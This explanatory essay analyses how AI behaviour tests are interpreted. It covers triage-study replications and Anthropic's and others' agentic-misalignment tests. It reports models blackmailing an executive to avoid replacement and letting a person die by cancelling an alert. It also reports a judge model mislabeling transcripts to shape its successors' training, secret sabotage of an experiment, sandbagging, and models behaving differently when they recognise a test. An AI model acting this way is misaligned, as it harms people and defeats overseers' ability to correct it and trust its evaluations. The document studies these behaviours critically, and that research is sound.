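In the version of 21 October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a test of six models on all 60 original vignettes: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man who mentions no misleading opinion and has no trouble getting care.

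The team had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician on the team checked the rewrites, and they replaced eight that had changed the content or made the problem sound more or less urgent. The models then answered both versions of each vignette, with a letter and in free text. They gave two answers per vignette in every format except free text with the original wording, where they gave one.

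| | Answer with a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% correct overall; 17% of emergencies under-triaged | 80.6% correct overall; 35% of emergencies under-triaged |
| Patient-style message | 84.4% correct overall; 21% of emergencies under-triaged | 78.7% correct overall; 50% of emergencies under-triaged |

Free text did slightly worse overall, especially with patient-style messages. The grid doesn't fully separate wording from format, because the original prompt asks for a letter, an explanation and a confidence score, while the patient-style version allows only the letter.

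The overall differences are small and vary between models. Changing from the original prompt to patient-style messages with free text lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about nine percentage points, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or the two Gemini models. The team's statistical test gave a 2% probability that an average difference this large would arise by chance. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treats 360 pairs of models and vignettes as independent when all six models answered the same 60 vignettes.

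Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why their two studies disagree:

- The first study used different scenarios, and some of its patient-style messages left out measurements. The second kept every fact.
- The first study removed the system prompt and the answer format together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. The second had no system prompt in any format.
- LLM judges had to turn free text into letters, and much of the apparent loss in the second study happened at that step.

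The first two reasons are convincing. The third helps explain why free text did worse than letters in the second study. It doesn't explain why the first study found the opposite, because LLM judges also graded the free text in that study.

A further small experiment shows how much the instructions alone can affect scores. The team added a long instruction to the patient-style messages, telling the model to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a problem is from how soon it needs treatment. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 66.7%. Each model answered each vignette only once. An earlier version of the team's software had misread answers with certain formatting, which made some models look too cautious until the team fixed it.

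### When "see a doctor today" counts as a failure

The rise from 17% to 50% overstates how much more dangerous the models' advice was in free text, because every free-text answer that counted as under-triage received a C, never an A or B. For the DKA patient without measurements, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting medical care the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. For the asthma patient without measurements, they advised care within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

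The four-level scale has no letter for "today", so a judge has to choose between C, which allows a wait of up to two days, and D, which means going to the emergency department now. The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, usually chose C because they were told to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. When the models had to answer the same message about DKA with a letter, they chose D every time.

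Even with those instructions, the choice between C and D could depend on the judge. The six models each answered the symptoms-only DKA vignette once in free text with the original wording. One judge labelled one of the six answers as D, and the other labelled five as D. Across the four emergency vignettes in that format, the under-triage rate was 46% by one judge's labels and 25% by the other's, and the table gives the average, 35%. The judges disagreed much less often across all 60 vignettes, on 11.5% of the answers to patient-style messages.

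Fraile Navarro and colleagues searched the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages for key phrases and found that 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. In 37%, the model asked the patient at least one question. These counts are rough because nobody read and classified all the answers, but they show that the test often scored the start of a conversation as if it were the final advice.

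The safety of such advice depends partly on what the patient does next. Someone who has a glucose meter and follows the instructions may reach hospital quickly, but someone who reads only "get seen today" may wait until the evening. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a trial in which people misapplied a chatbot's advice even when it was correct, and they regard DKA as an emergency by definition, however mild it looks. The objection that C misrepresents the models' advice is therefore fair, but it doesn't prove the advice was good enough.

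### What the clinician thought

To check the judges, the physician who had reviewed the rewrites graded 24 answers without seeing the judges' labels. The team deliberately included many hard cases. The two judges agreed on only 13 of 24 answers. The physician's label matched at least one judge on 14 of 23 answers and both judges on four.

The team then went back to 15 answers where the physician had disagreed with both judges or with the original study's answer key. It asked the physician what the model had recommended and, separately, what the physician would recommend. The physician now agreed with at least one judge about the model's recommendation in all 15 cases, but the physician's own recommendation fell within the answer key's accepted range in only six.

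Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that some apparent errors by models are really disagreements between clinicians about the right level of care. That is probably true, but six out of 15 greatly overstates how often it happens. The team chose many of those answers because the physician disagreed with the key. The audit also relied on one physician, an author of the paper, whereas the original key came from three physicians, also authors, who had agreed closely with each other.

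The physician rated 20 of 23 answers as clinically safe. Only two of the audited answers came from the symptoms-only asthma and DKA vignettes, and the physician considered C appropriate for both. The audit is a useful second opinion, but two answers are too few to show whether the models' emergency advice was safe.

The asthma case is the most disputed. One version includes measurements, among them a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as a sign that the patient may soon be unable to breathe adequately. In the version without measurements, the patient has wheezed for hours and used an inhaler four times, but can still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted D as the right answer for both versions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question this, particularly for the version without measurements. For the version with measurements,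 all six models chose D every time they had to give a letter, which supports the original answer.

### Did the format cause ChatGPT Health's failures?

Comparing the results for each vignette casts doubt on the claim in the title *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives measured triage failure*. The table shows how many responses recommended too little urgency.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient-style message and letter | Six models, patient-style message and free text |
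|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |

(Where the last column gives two numbers, they come from the two judges.)

The last column adds up to 50%, close to the original 51.6%, but the failures occurred in different cases. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the DKA patient without measurements, while the six models often did so in free text. The similar totals are therefore a coincidence and don't show that the second study recreated the original failure.

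The first row is stronger evidence against the title. ChatGPT Health usually failed on asthma with measurements. The six models never did, and they received the same prompt and had to choose from the same letters, so the format can't explain the difference. The choice of variant can't explain it either, because ChatGPT Health also failed on the reference variant, which the other models got right. Something about ChatGPT Health probably mattered, such as its instructions or its underlying model, which the original team's log recorded as "gpt-5-mini thinking". Neither study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues included that model. Testing it through the API would have been closer to a reproduction, though it still wouldn't have tested the product.

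In discussing the limits of their work, Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the way OpenAI set up the product may have combined with the test format to produce the failures. The evidence fits that explanation better than it fits the claim in their paper's title.

The 51.6% and 17% figures are also less comparable than they look, because the first covers 16 variants of each vignette and the second covers only one. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in one of the four reference variants (25%). That figure is based on only four responses and is favourable to ChatGPT Health, because the reference variant was the only one of 16 in which it sent the symptoms-only asthma patient to the emergency department.

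Using only reference variants may have made the other models look better too. In a check during the first study, Claude Opus 4.6 received all 16 variants of the symptoms-only DKA vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants that had no misleading opinion from someone else, but in only one of the eight that included such an opinion. The second study's 17% figure does not include any of these harder variants.

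### Which findings held up?

Neither repeat used ChatGPT Health, so neither tested whether the original result can be reproduced. But some of the original findings also appeared in other models. The six models gave an acceptable answer to 81.8% of the vignettes with the original prompt, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same variants. They also tended to choose C for the asthma patient without measurements, whatever the format.

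The evidence partly supports the claim that misleading opinions affect recommendations. In the original study, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 3.3% of borderline cases without such an opinion and 13.3% with one. Futurism reported that these opinions made the chatbot almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms, but that figure is an odds ratio from a regression. The share of changed recommendations rose only fourfold, and about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect on cases with one right answer, such as DKA. Claude Opus 4.6's results suggest that other models can be misled even in such cases, but GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every variant of the DKA vignette.

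The repeats do contradict the broader claim that leading chatbots in general miss about half of emergencies when given this prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not make that claim in the published paper. Their first manuscript had "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" in its title, but after a reviewer warned that this was too general, they named only ChatGPT Health in the final title.

The repeats did not test one of the original study's most worrying findings. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a US suicide crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in none when the vignette also included normal test results. The banner is part of the app, so researchers who test models through an API can't check it.

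There was also no test of a full conversation, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues call the most important missing experiment, including in their own work. They propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model that requests a glucose reading would get one before giving its final advice. Until someone tries this on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's claim that the original test misrepresents ordinary use remains plausible but unproven.

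## What can behaviour show about what is inside the model?

The dispute over ChatGPT Health was partly about whether its failures came from the model, the product around it or the test. Readers of a stress test often also want to learn about the model's internal properties, such as its goals, its beliefs or a limit on how much it can handle. Saved answers are some evidence about these, but much better evidence for more modest claims.

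### Four claims of increasing strength

The chatbot in the invented research group's study abandoned a correct answer in 12 of 30 conversations. The group could make any of the claims below, but each after the first needs all the support the previous one needs, plus more.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot gave up a correct answer in this conversation." | A complete and authentic record |
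| "It did so in 40% of the conversations in our test." | A stated metric, a reliable grader, the number of scenarios and runs, and the name and date of the system |
| "It tends to give up correct answers when users object." | Similar results with new scenarios, wordings and graders |
| "It gives up because it has learned to put agreement before accuracy." | Evidence that this cause, rather than some other, produces the behaviour |

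Even the simplest claim can mislead if the record is incomplete. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit by posing as a blind person who needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps software out of websites. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the researcher steered GPT-4 towards the lie.

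A rate from one test may also be a poor guide to results on another test of the same behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* covered nine behavioural evaluations and nine models, three of which were run both with and without reasoning. In one experiment, it generated new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, measured how the models behaved in them, and used the results to predict which conditions in the original evaluation would produce the behaviour most often. The average correlation between predicted and measured results was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The experiment tested predictions about differences between conditions, so a model's overall rate might still carry over to another test, though it isn't safe to assume that it does.

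### What research can a closed model support?

Michaelov and colleagues identify three obstacles to research on closed models. The versioning problem is that a system may change or disappear, so its past answers may not reflect how the current system with the same name behaves. The credit assignment problem, described earlier, is that outsiders can't separate the language model from hidden parts of the product. The information restriction problem is that outsiders usually receive only text, without the probabilities and internal states behind it.

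When ChatGPT Health chose C for a patient with asthma, for example, the model might have given D a probability of 45% or 1%, and the letter doesn't show which. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the number it writes may not match the probability it computed.

Which of these obstacles matter depends on the aim of the research:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
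|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if credit assignment is solved too | Yes |
| Explain behaviour using outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour using internal workings | No | Sometimes; researchers may also need the training data or code |

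Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for the last four aims. This conclusion is too strict for claims about products. A test of ChatGPT in October is evidence about what its users received in October, even if OpenAI changed it in November and nobody outside the company knows which component produced the behaviour. Testing an open-weight model could not have shown whether Claude was giving voters wrong deadlines. Michaelov and colleagues partly accept this point, since they recommend studying the systems people use when the question is how AI affects those people.

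The framework also gives too little weight to comparisons within one system. A tester who alternates two prompts over the same few hours can compare them fairly without knowing the exact version, because an update is unlikely to affect only one of them. Repeated runs can also recover some of the missing information. After 1,000 runs, a tester can estimate how often the system answers C or D to within about three percentage points, although measuring rare answers would take many more runs.

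The framework seems about right for claims about the inside of a model. Even a thousand more answers from the same product would not separate the model's effects from those of its filters or reveal the model's internal states.

### From "it failed under pressure" to "it has this goal"

An argument from a failure to a goal or a limit needs at least five premises:

1. The failure happened as reported.
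2. The pressure caused it, so the model fails less often without the pressure.
3. The language model was responsible, rather than a filter or a cap on the length of the answer.
4. The model would behave in much the same way outside the test.
5. The proposed goal or limit explains the results better than other properties of the model would.

Several rival explanations attack the third and fourth premises.

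| Rival explanation | How it could produce the result | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | A forced choice turns reasonable advice into a failing letter | Ask for the same decision in several formats |
| Filter | A safety program blocks an answer the model would have given | Remove sensitive words that don't matter to the task |
| Output limit | The model runs out of tokens before it finishes | Record why each answer ended, and raise the limit |
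| Role-play | The prompt reads like a story, and the model continues it | Keep the same choice but change the names and setting |
| Recognising the test | The model acts differently because it treats the situation as a test | Compare realistic and obviously artificial versions |

Some of these have already come up. The refusals Arize got from Claude Opus 4.7 apparently came from a filter, and an output limit was one issue in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*.

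The last premise is the hardest to establish, because different internal properties can produce the same failures. If the invented chatbot fails more often when users object, the cause may be that training rewarded agreement, that the chatbot was unsure of the date to begin with, or that it treats a user's correction as new evidence. If uncertainty is the cause, the chatbot should keep its answers on facts that it gets right every time when nobody objects. If it changes those answers too, uncertainty becomes a poor explanation, though the other two remain possible.

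### What a failure or a pass leaves open

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The distinction matters for chatbots too. In the asthma experiment from the last section, GPT-5.2 always recommended emergency care in free text, but someone who saw only its letter answers might have concluded that it could not recognise the emergency.

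Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) add a qualification in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a version of their replication with a more cautious title. The model gives a separate answer in each format, so their comparison can't fully distinguish a change in what the model recommends from a change in how the recommendation is scored.

Passing a test does not prove that a model lacks a bad disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A model can have a disposition that the test doesn't reveal, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A chatbot can pass because the test had too few runs to catch a rare failure, the scenarios did not include the circumstances that trigger it, or the model behaved differently in the test than it does in ordinary use. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System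 Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Summerfield and colleagues make a related distinction between capability and propensity. They discuss a study of sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. The researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that the models can underperform on request, but not that they would do so unprompted. The result could also be explained by models' ordinary tendency to follow instructions.

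### Anthropic's blackmail test

A set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025 is the best-known attempt to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Anthropic used the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model working as an agent takes harmful action against the people it works for in order to protect its goals or itself.

Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes the main scenario. The model is deployed at a fictional company and has access to its emails. These show that the company is about to replace the model and that the person behind the decision is having an extramarital affair. The designers left the model no real options except accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

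Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and so let an executive die.

These results show that the models could produce blackmail in this scenario and that several did so most of the time. Because models from different companies behaved similarly, a quirk of Claude's training is unlikely to explain all the results. The results don't show how often the models would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic said it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options.

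Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research, like the ape research, relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories, and uses words such as "willing" and "pretending" that presuppose a human-like mind. They also think the blackmail scenario closed off other options, applied strong pressure and encouraged the behaviour it was supposed to detect.

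They also propose a harmless comparison, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better. If the model wavers, it is torn between conflicting goals, as models are in some tests of whether they resist being shut down, but nobody would find this alarming. The comparison would help to show how much of the behaviour comes from contradictory instructions. It can't replace the blackmail test, though, because recommending the wrong dessert harms nobody, and that test was partly meant to find out whether a model's safety training would still hold when the only way to reach its goal was harmful.

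Others read the results as evidence of intent. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, quotes a run in which GPT-4.5 wrote of an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" and weighed the risks before drafting the threat. The commentary argues that a court would call this intent rather than error if a human extortionist had written it. The model's written reasoning is good evidence that the threat was not an accidental slip, since it connects the affair, the threat and the replacement. But the reasoning is also an output, and a model continuing a thriller would write the same reasoning for a villain.

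Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which models changed their answers after seeing a hint, but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. (Elsewhere in the same paper, they give 20–30% as the share of cases in which the models failed to mention it.)

### Was the model playing a part?

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance shows what the actor can do, but not how the actor behaves at home. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar weakness in their own test. The software developer Simon Willison highlights their reference to "Chekhov's gun", the principle that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. The prompts mentioned the affair and the replacement close together, which may have suggested to the model that it should use one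 to prevent the other.

Anthropic has since found more direct evidence for this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety examples Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction.

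Two experiments support them. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high when the AI was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail, and misbehaviour fell. Training on both these stories and documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

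This is stronger evidence than a transcript, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. It still doesn't fully isolate the cause, since training on the stories and documents may have given the model better values as well as new expectations about fiction. Role-play would also be a worrying explanation, because an agent that treats its work as a thriller can send real threats if it has access to a real email account.

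### How much does a perfect score mean?

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier report on Haiku 4.5. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for the blackmail scenarios and two similar sets because the model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

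Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can lower the score without fixing the wider misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike those it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models.

In their experiments, training Sonnet 4 on examples of models resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with much less data, and led to better results on a broader set of tests. The perfect scores of models from Opus 4.5 onwards are therefore better evidence of a real improvement than Haiku 4.5's, because Anthropic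 did not train these later models on close copies of the test. However, their scores still cover only a few kinds of scenario.

### When the model recognises a test

Anthropic also ran a version of the blackmail test with an added instruction about whether the scenario was real. The blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

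Anthropic grouped the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning them itself, so the difference between the groups doesn't establish that models behave better when they recognise a test. That may still be true, in which case tests make models look safer than they are. But the model may have become absorbed in the story in some runs, leading it both to state that the story was real and to blackmail, without one causing the other. No mixture of 55% and 6.5% can exceed 55%, so the added instruction, or some other difference in the set-up, must also have lowered the overall rate from 96%.

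A newer result points slightly the other way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of a fictional AI experiment that the models had supposedly objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in seven of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in a test and in four of the other eight. These groups are much too small to show a difference, but they give no sign that suspecting a test made this model behave better. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced striking failures, so the 11 out of 20 shows that the behaviour recurs but doesn't measure how common it is in general.

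Counting only what a model writes can miss most of the problem. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises Anthropic's measurements on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. By examining the model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts. The breakdown by turn was:

- no sign of test recognition: 83.0%
- unclear internal signs: 9.4%
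- internal signs only: 6.5%
- a written statement only: 0.8%
- both: 0.3%

Only about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs also had a written statement by the model that it might be in a test. The internal measurement is also imperfect. It gave a clear sign in only about a quarter of the turns with such a statement.

Models are increasingly recognising when they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. Its internal activity also appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases. Anthropic said it had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects" from this.

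GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it can be to interpret a pass. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, discusses what seems to be the same test. It argues that the artificial set-up was easy to recognise and that, in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

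This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that Astra passed because it recognised the test. If Astra behaved well only when it was thinking about grading, it should have failed some of the runs in which it didn't mention grading, and it failed none of them. The critic can reply that Astra may have recognised the test without writing that it had, as Mythos Preview often seemed to. To decide between these explanations, testers would need to know how often Sol had recognised the test, or to rerun the test after making Astra less likely to recognise it.

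A company with access to a model's weights can try to make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention being in a test less often. The company could then check whether the model's behaviour got worse. Outsiders can only make their scenarios more realistic and hope that the model no longer recognises them as tests.

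### Changing one sentence

Outsiders can still get strong evidence about causes by changing one part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same. Lynch and colleagues did this in another experiment, using 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with a system for monitoring citizens. The model under test had to act as a judge and label whether Sonnet had followed the order. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

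One version of the prompt told the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that Anthropic would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The judge gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. Another version said that Anthropic would use the transcripts labelled "compliant" for this instead, and the rate of wrong labels fell to 3.3%. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference, even if repeated attempts on each transcript added no information and there were effectively only 18 trials.

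This establishes that the stated consequence affected the label. A filter, a forced format or difficulty in understanding the transcripts can't explain the change, because they were the same in both versions. (An output limit did affect the size of the effect. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the measured rate was 50.0%, because some answers stopped before the model reached a label. Lynch and colleagues raised the limit to 32,000.)

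It is less clear why the consequence mattered. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the judge preferred one outcome for future models and chose the label accordingly. But some Claude models wrote that the instructions looked like an attempt to manipulate them, so they may have been reacting to a suspicious prompt. The definition of "compliant" was also ambiguous, and some judges reasoned that Sonnet had complied with Anthropic's wishes by refusing. With a stricter definition, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

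The best evidence for a preference comes from a version of the experiment in which the judge could decline to choose a label. Opus 4.8 usually declined, but it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts, compared with at most 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. A model that was merely suspicious or confused could have declined every time. A preference about the outcome could therefore reasonably explain the wrong labels, though the experiment doesn't show how the model represents that preference or whether it would affect other tasks.

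### Asking the model about itself

A model's predictions about its own behaviour can be wrong, though asking for them would be much easier than testing the model. *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions about themselves with how they had behaved. One of its evaluations closely resembles the invented study, because it measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pushback. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every school subject. Because the predictions were all the same, nobody could tell from them in which subjects it was most likely to give way.

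Across all the evaluations, the correlations with measured behaviour were:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
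| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour about as well as asking about AI in general, and other models' answers were at least as good. This suggests that a model asked about itself mostly draws on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, rather than on special knowledge of its own tendencies. Newer and larger models did not do detectably better, although the study could not rule out a small improvement.

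Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A chatbot's assurance that it would never blackmail anyone is therefore very weak evidence of how it would act. An admission that it would blackmail someone is not much better, since it may reflect text about AI in its training data.

### Looking inside another model

To observe internal causes directly, researchers have to use open-weight models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues took this approach to the dispute over ChatGPT Health in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026). They gave the same 60 medical cases to three small models (two sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen3-8B) and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer.

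The effect of the format differed even between the two Gemma models. Both were right in 71.7% of cases with free text, but with letters the smaller one scored 55.0% and the larger one 81.7%. Much of the smaller model's drop came from how the letters were assigned to the options, and its score rose to 69.8% when the researchers shuffled the letters.

The team then examined internal activity with a sparse autoencoder and with probes. A sparse autoencoder is a program that splits this activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the activity, in this case whether the patient might need emergency care. The team scored its probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

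While the models were reading the case, medical features were active and the probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Just before the models chose a letter, the medical features that Fraile Navarro and colleagues had identified were inactive, and the probe scores had fallen to 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen. The researchers think this fits the idea that the models process the medical facts in much the same way in both formats, and that the format affects how they turn those facts into an answer.

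The evidence for that idea is weaker than it first appears. These models read from left to right, and the instruction to choose a letter came after the medical case, so their internal activity while reading the case had to be the same in both formats, as the team acknowledges. The probe scores also fell before free-text answers, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the fall can't by itself explain why the formats gave different results.

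Most importantly, when the team altered the features associated with the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of the model's 60 answers changed. Many more should have changed if those features were the main cause. The team therefore treats its measurements as signs of what the model is processing and leaves the cause open. So even full access to a model doesn't guarantee an explanation of its behaviour.

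Applying these findings to a closed model requires the further assumption that models affected by the answer format in similar ways are affected for the same internal reason. The two Gemma models gave opposite results, which lends little support to that assumption. ChatGPT Health also appears to have used a model that reasoned before answering, so the model would have written a long stretch of text between reading the case and choosing a letter. The small models' activity just before the answer may have no close equivalent in such a model.

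The assumption would be more convincing if researchers found the same cause in many open-weight models, including large ones that reason, and used it to predict something outsiders could check on closed models. For example, outsiders could shuffle the option letters in a closed model's questions. If its failures also depend on which letter goes with which option, it shares at least that part of the problem with the smaller Gemma model.

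### Can safety decisions wait for an explanation?

Many decisions don't require knowing the internal causes of a model's behaviour. A company considering whether to give an agent access to staff email needs to know how likely the agent is to send a threat, and what damage that would do. The threat would affect its recipient in the same way whether it came from something like self-preservation or from imitating a thriller.

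Behaviour can also be predicted without being explained. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the measured behaviour of other models was the best predictor, even though it involved no theory of why they behaved as they did. Companies already revise their safety judgements in response to behaviour. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

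This approach can fail when new situations differ from the ones already measured. The same predictor had a correlation of 0.89 for reward hacking but −0.09 for one test of whether agents follow company policies. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate would have poorly predicted its behaviour in less familiar situations. Knowing the cause of a behaviour helps most in these cases, because it can indicate which differences between situations matter.

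How much evidence a decision needs also depends on what happens if it is wrong. One well-documented case of blackmail in an artificial test may be enough reason to have a person approve an agent's emails, since this precaution takes little effort and can be dropped later. A perfect score on the same test is a much weaker reason to remove that approval, particularly if the model may have detected the test.

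## What would make these results easier to reproduce?

Testers can remove many of the obstacles described so far by publishing a fuller record of what they did. They can't stop a closed model from changing or disappearing, so part of the solution depends on the companies.

### A minimum record

The table lists what researchers should record when they publish a test. The middle column shows example entries from the invented study, in which a chatbot abandoned correct answers in 12 of 30 conversations.

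| What to record | Invented study | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and interface | The company's API, with web search and memory off | A second team tests the app, which is a different product |
| Snapshot and dates | Snapshot dated 15 January 2026, tested 2–6 March; version name saved from every response | Nobody can tell a changed model from a failed reproduction |
| Prompts and settings | Every message word for word; no system prompt; temperature 1; reasoning off | A small difference in wording or settings changes the result |
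| Load | Three objections per conversation, each under 20 words, with no new arguments | One team objects once and another ten times |
| Metric | Share of all 30 conversations that ended with a wrong answer; no refusals or errors | Readers confuse a share of conversations with a share of scenarios |
| Sample plan | Six scenarios written before testing; one run of each on each of five days; no runs dropped | Readers mistake 30 related conversations for 30 independent ones |
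| Grader | An LLM judge, with its snapshot and full prompt; one person also graded all 30 | A new judge changes the score, and the chatbot seems to have changed |
| Raw outputs | All 30 conversations and every verdict | Nobody can check the count once the model is gone |

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, already covers part of this. Each of its 14 items won more than two thirds of the votes in a panel of 80 experts. The items include the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the prompts and the code. None covers the load or the denominator, and conversation transcripts are optional. That may suit a study that uses a model to sort survey answers, but when a study tests the model itself, the transcripts are the data.

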